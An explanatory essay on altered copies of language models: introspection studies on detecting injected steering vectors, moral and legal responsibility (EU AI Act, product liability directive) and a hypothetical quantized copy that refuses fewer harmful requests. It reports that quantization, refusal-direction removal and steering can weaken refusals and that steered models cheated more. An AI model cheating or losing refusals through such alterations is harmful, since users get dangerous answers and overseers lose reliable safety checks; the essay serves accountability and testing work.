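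*Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* suggests two reasons patients may be unaware of their decline. Damage to the frontal lobes can impair the ability to notice errors, and memory loss can lead patients to judge themselves by what they could do before the illness. An altered model could easily make the second kind of mistake, because much of what it says about itself comes from training that preceded the alteration. A copy that has stopped refusing requests about weapons might still say that it refuses them, because that was true of the reference model.

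### Can a model notice an alteration?

Researchers have mainly used steering to test whether a model can detect changes to itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a vector for a concept such as bread in some trials and nothing in others. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

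Other experiments used open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B and other models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested seven models before and after training them to detect injections. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models which of ten words, if any, had received a vector, in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models during ordinary test questions and asked whether anything had changed.

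| Study | Models | Alterations noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, at the best settings | None in 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen, 32 billion weights | 0.3%, or 39.9% with an encouraging prompt | 0.6 points higher with that prompt |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Seven open models | 0% to 8.1% before training, 43.3% to 95.5% after | 0% after training |
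| Zou and colleagues | Three models, 4 to 12 billion weights | 44% to 66% located correctly | 11% to 37% |
| Ferrara | Eight models, 0.5 to 15 billion weights | No better than chance | About as many as correct reports |

Newer models may do better than these. Lindsey's most capable models did best, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

The last two rows probably differ because the studies were designed differently. Zou and colleagues used the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that had given the best results in earlier trials, and the models picked from a fixed list of answers. Ferrara tried a wider range of alterations and got an AUROC of 0.5007, about chance, over more than 11,000 pairs of trials. So small models can notice an injection under favorable conditions, but they can't be relied on to report an arbitrary one.

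In several cases, the model contained information about the alteration that didn't appear in its answer. A probe in Ferrara's study detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection in the activations, but these signs faded in the last layers, and the model's answer was that nothing had happened. The encouraging prompt in the table was a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

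Alignment training may be partly responsible, because it often teaches models to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the refusal direction from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. This makes self-reports harder to use. If an alteration weakens refusal, a model might report that something is wrong more often because it has become more willing to say so.

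It is also unclear what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had seemed good at detecting injections often reported an injection in these trials too, and they still confused the two cases when they were allowed to answer that the prompt was responsible. They may have detected only that something was unusual. That would still be a useful warning, but users' unusual prompts would repeatedly cause false alarms.

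Models are worse at identifying what has changed than at detecting a change. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect an injected concept without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process images often wrongly reported the injected concept as something visible in the picture.

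Training a model to detect steering improves detection but can make the model less safe. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts it hadn't seen in training. But the trained models responded to vectors resembling those in the training data and mostly failed to detect random ones, so they would probably miss rounding errors. Detecting the steering also didn't help the models resist it. When tested with vectors that pushed them toward wrong answers, the trained models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. The training also raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% when nobody was steering it, so adding this kind of self-check could itself shift a model's values.

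None of these experiments tested whether a quantized or pruned copy can tell that its weights have changed, which is probably harder than detecting an injected vector. A vector injected at a few words leaves the activations at earlier words unchanged, so the model can compare the altered activations with normal ones. In a quantized copy, every activation comes from the rounded weights, so the model has no normal activations to use for comparison.

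## Who is responsible when an altered model causes harm?

A model can't pay compensation, so when an altered copy harms someone, the people who built, altered, served or sold it have to answer for the harm. Whoever chose to serve the copy without testing it usually deserves the largest share of the blame. The European Union's rules for AI models rarely cover someone who only quantizes or steers a model, but its new product liability law, which applies from December 9, 2026, may well cover them.

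### When does a brain injury excuse a person?

An injured person may have an excuse if they couldn't control what they did, couldn't understand that it was wrong, or acted on desires that weren't really their own. Philosophers disagree about how these grounds relate to each other.

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both take the drug because they crave it, but one hates the craving and wants to resist it, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt argued that only the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own. The tumor patient who said that an urge had overridden his restraint resembles the unwilling addict. The theory works less well when an injury also changes what people think of their own desires. By Frankfurt's account, a dementia patient who is content with his new callousness would seem to be acting on his own will.

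Susan Wolf's 1987 example of JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, raises the same problem. JoJo grows up to be as cruel as his father and fully approves of who he is. Wolf argues that he still isn't responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that cruelty is wrong. By her standard, the two young adults who suffered brain damage as infants and reasoned poorly about moral questions have a better excuse than EVR, who reasoned well but didn't act on his reasoning.

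In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set two conditions for moral responsibility. First, the process that produces the action must respond to reasons, meaning that the person recognizes a sensible range of them and would act differently for at least some. Second, the process must be the person's own, which depends partly on whether the person has come to accept being held accountable for what it leads them to do. Someone whose values a surgeon had secretly rewritten overnight would fail the second condition, even if they were fully rational.

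A person can also be responsible because of an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver answers for having chosen to drink. The Dutch patient who, while competent, chose to live with a stimulator that made him manic could share responsibility for what he predictably did afterward, though his decision to live in a psychiatric hospital would count in his favor.

### What a scan can't settle

Two Italian murder cases show how courts use evidence of brain damage. Scarpazza, Ferracuti and colleagues (2018) explain in *The charm of structural neuroimaging in insanity evaluations* that the legal test in Italy is whether the defendant was able to understand and to will.

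In 2014 a man in his forties killed a woman who was out jogging, and a judge found him not responsible. About ten years earlier he had been in a car accident, and a scan showed damage to both sides of his prefrontal cortex. He had been married and employed, but after the accident he couldn't keep a job for more than a few months, and he served a year in jail for sexually harassing women in the street. He did badly on tests of suppressing automatic responses, became verbally aggressive toward the examiner, and seemed not to grasp the consequences of what he had done.

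Gianfranco Stevanin, who killed six women, had damage to both frontal lobes and signs of poor impulse control. The defense argued that he couldn't stop once sexual activity had begun, and he was initially found not responsible. But he had done the same things with his fiancée without killing her, and he had dismembered and hidden his victims' bodies, which poor impulse control doesn't explain. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he could respond to a reason to stop, so his injury didn't reduce his responsibility.

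Both men had frontal damage and similar symptoms, so the difference came from how they behaved in other situations. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, because the first man threw his victim's body off a cliff, possibly to hide it, although he returned to the scene the next day.

Scarpazza and colleagues add a made-up case in which a driver has run a man over and a scan shows extra gray matter in a region linked to binge drinking. The scan is actually of one of the researchers, but it could lead people to conclude that the driver was drunk. They recommend establishing the symptoms first, then their link to the crime, and only then looking for an explanation in the brain. They also warn against treating the crime itself as a symptom.

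The same order makes sense for a model. A mismatched checksum doesn't show what caused a harmful answer, just as a lesion on a scan doesn't show what caused a person's behavior. One harmful answer also doesn't show that the copy's refusals have weakened, since the reference model might have given the same answer.

### Why the question changes for AI

If a tumor excuses a patient for causing harm, there may be nobody else to blame, because nobody put the tumor there. But someone chose to quantize, prune or steer the model, so evidence that the alteration caused the harm suggests that a person is responsible. Whether the model deserves blame also matters less than whether a patient does, since a company can repair or withdraw a faulty copy either way.

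The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do. Altered models fit this description only partly. Nobody can reliably predict which way a particular 4-bit copy will shift, but comparing its refusals with the reference model's is fairly easy. Unpredictability is therefore no excuse for a person who could have tested a copy but didn't.

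| Party | What they could foresee | What they could test | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That others would compress a popular open model | The reference model and common compressed formats | The original weights, license and warnings |
| Whoever quantized or pruned the model | That refusals might change | The copy against the original | The method, precision and sample text |
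| Host | That customers might assume they were getting the tested version | The copy as it runs | Which copy runs, and under what name |
| Deployer | Who would use the product, and for what | The finished product | The choice of host, filters and warnings |
| Hardware supplier | That some faults would occur, but not which answers they would affect | Chips and memory | Error correction and defective parts |
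| Whoever set a steering vector | The intended change, and that side effects are common | The steered model | The direction, strength and timing |

One company can fill several of these roles. A host that quantizes a model has no excuse for not knowing the model's precision, while a deployer that rents the model may have to rely on what the host says.

The person who sets a steering vector is the least able to claim that its intended effect surprised them. If they strengthen desperation and the model cheats more, Anthropic's experiments would have led them to expect something close to that. They could be less to blame for a rare side effect, but Ong and colleagues found side effects in at least a third of the pairs of behaviors they tested, so steering without checking for them would be careless.

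Hardware suppliers can foresee faults in general and reduce them with error correction, but they can't test every model their customers will run. They are more clearly at fault if they keep selling a chip they know to be defective.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under their own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

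Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Recital 128, a system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment. The recital gives a change of operating system as one example, so the change doesn't have to involve training.

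*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research center CERRE, describes a personnel department that adjusts the scoring weights in a hiring tool and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Steering could raise the same problem. CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. If a provider included 4-bit copies in it, later quantization could count as a foreseen change, but this would be reasonable only if the provider had tested those copies.

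Changing one system can also cause problems in others that depend on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring system gets a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. A second system uses those scores to trigger alarms, and it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, a safety filter tuned to a 16-bit model's answers might miss problems in the answers of a 4-bit copy.

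Someone who substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system can become its new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the first provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, and to give it technical access for testing where relevant. These duties don't apply if the first provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

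These rules will not help someone harmed in December 2026, because the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, start on December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start in 2028. Many chatbots aren't high-risk systems. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment to compare a modified version with, so the test for substantial modification doesn't fit them well.

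### A threshold that quantization won't reach

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) counts a model as the same model after its own provider quantizes it. Old test results may still no longer hold after quantization. If the model is classed as having "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm, the provider must keep assessing the risk throughout the model's life.

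Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, one indication of this is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

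Quantization comes nowhere near this. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about six operations per weight for each token:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23 operations. The compression methods that Felicio tested each used 65,536 tokens of sample text. Running that text through the same model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or roughly 10^15 operations. The threshold is more than 200 million times higher. The rounding itself takes more computation, but not nearly enough to reach the threshold. Retraining a pruned model on a million tokens to repair it also falls far short, and making a steering vector usually takes very little computation.

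The compute test was designed for further training, where more computation usually means more change. It works badly for quantization, which can remove most of a small model's refusals with almost no computation. However, the one-third threshold is only "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly. A regulator could argue that a copy that no longer refused requests about biological weapons posed a significantly different systemic risk.

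The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more definite, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. A later Commission FAQ, reported in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, links duties to operational control as well as the level of modification. Operational control would be a better guide than compute to a host's responsibility.

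### The new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is more likely to matter to someone harmed by an altered model. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

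Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the directive doesn't use a compute threshold. Where product safety rules don't set their own test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. Someone who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the product counts as a manufacturer.

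A 4-bit copy that refuses far fewer dangerous requests could meet both conditions, however little computation the rounding took. So could a steered model.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, including death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to personal property. A copy that became more politically biased or wrote more stereotyped answers would usually cause none of these. The directive's preamble says that information isn't a product, so companies may argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is only information. A claimant could reply that the defect was in the software that produced the answer.

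In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary, makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. But many state courts hold a manufacturer liable if it could have foreseen the change, and the developer of a popular open model can easily foresee quantization.

### A copy that refuses less

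Suppose a developer releases an open model that refuses 95% of harmful requests. Someone makes a 4-bit copy that refuses 75%, and nobody measures the difference. In January 2027 a host starts offering the copy to businesses under the original model's name, and another company uses it in a general advice app. A user asks how to take a dangerous dose of a drug, follows the app's instructions and is seriously injured.

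The alteration might not have caused the injury, because the original also answers 5% of such requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the original would answer 50 and the copy 250, so the original would have refused at least 200 (80%) of the requests the copy answered. If the copy had refused 92% of requests instead, it would have answered 80, and the original would have refused at least 30 (37.5%) of those. From these averages alone, we can be sure that an alteration is the more likely cause only if it more than doubled the rate of harmful answers.

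An investigator can get better evidence by sending the user's actual request many times to both the original model and the altered copy. If the original answers it twice in 100 tries and the copy answers it 60 times, that is very strong evidence that the alteration led to the harmful answer. This test works only if the host has kept the conversation, the exact copy and its settings.

The **app company** is the easiest target for a claim. It sold the finished product, so under the European Union's directive it is liable even if the defect came from the host's model. A clause in its terms of service can't remove this liability to the user. The user can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, and a company that pays can try to recover money from the others. The app company could also share the moral blame, particularly if it never asked what precision it was buying or tested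 how the model responded to dangerous requests.

The **host** has the weakest moral position because it chose which copy to serve and presented it under the name of a model with better test results. It may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the host might argue that the 16-bit version is just a better product. That argument is hard to defend if the host advertised the original's safety scores, since a product's presentation affects how much safety people can expect.

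The liability of **whoever quantized the model** depends on whether they supplied it commercially. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who shares a copy online would normally be protected, though they still have a moral reason to label it as untested. A company that sold the copy could count as a manufacturer. A host that quantized the model itself is responsible in both roles.

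The **developer** can argue that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the original. An open license complicates this defense. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents" to it, and a license that lets anyone modify the model might count as consent. If so, the developer would lose its defense, and the person who quantized the model might escape the rule on modifiers. That would be an odd result, since the developer may never have seen the quantized copy. No court has had a chance to decide this yet. The developer's moral responsibility is greater if it recommended 4-bit use without testing it, or if it knew that refusals failed at that precision and didn't disclose it.

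The **hardware supplier** is not responsible here, because the chips worked correctly. If a faulty chip had caused the answer, the user would have trouble proving it, since a temporary fault may leave no trace. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely.

If the app company in this example had added a steering vector to make the model more agreeable, and the vector had led it to refuse less often, the company would be responsible for the alteration as well as the product. A court may also reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault, for example by working hard to get around the app's warnings.

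### Disclosing precision and steering

The user in this example couldn't have known which version of the model was answering. Disclosing the version would help most if the information reached people who can test the model, such as the app company, because few users know what "4-bit" means.

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) propose that operators log the steered layers and the steering strength for every answer, tell users about the steering, and run safety tests for each application and trait. Their system predicts which answer fits the intended trait, and they want it to skip steering when that prediction is uncertain.

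Results from one steering study support testing each application separately. The researchers steered two models with 8 billion weights toward various traits on yes-or-no questions. Steering one layer, chosen by a fixed rule, reversed 12 answers that had already matched the intended trait. Steering five layers reversed 249 such answers, more than the 228 it corrected. Of 942 cases in which steering badly damaged the text, 915 involved one trait in one model at one strength setting. A test on another trait or model could easily have missed the problem.

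Numerical precision deserves a similar label. A host could describe its copy of a model as fully as a good safety report would, and warn customers before switching to a different one. The European Commission's FAQ lists what developers must tell businesses that build on their models, including the architecture and the kind of training data, but it doesn't mention precision. Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers could specify it in the written agreements that the AI Act will require between them.

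Liability law alone may not lead hosts to keep good records. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence that it has. A host that never recorded its model's precision or steering has no such evidence to hand over. A separate duty to log these settings would fix this problem.

The most useful rule would require testing the version that customers get. A host that serves one 4-bit copy to thousands of businesses can compare it with the reference model once and share the results, which takes less work than having every customer repeat the test. Customers would still need to test their own prompts and filters, because those can change the model's behavior too.

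### Is anything owed to the altered model?

If a model has no interests, altering it can't wrong it, and only the effects on people and other beings matter. If it might have interests, the person altering it has some reason to avoid making it worse off. The evidence that models have interests is thin. OLMo 2 32B cancelled strong negative steering much more often than random steering, but it could do that without feeling discomfort.

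Low-effort precautions still seem reasonable, such as keeping the original weights and not applying strong negative steering for longer than an experiment requires. Keeping the weights makes quantization and pruning reversible, unlike most brain damage. Concern for the model wouldn't reduce what people owe to anyone it harms, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid paying by blaming its software.
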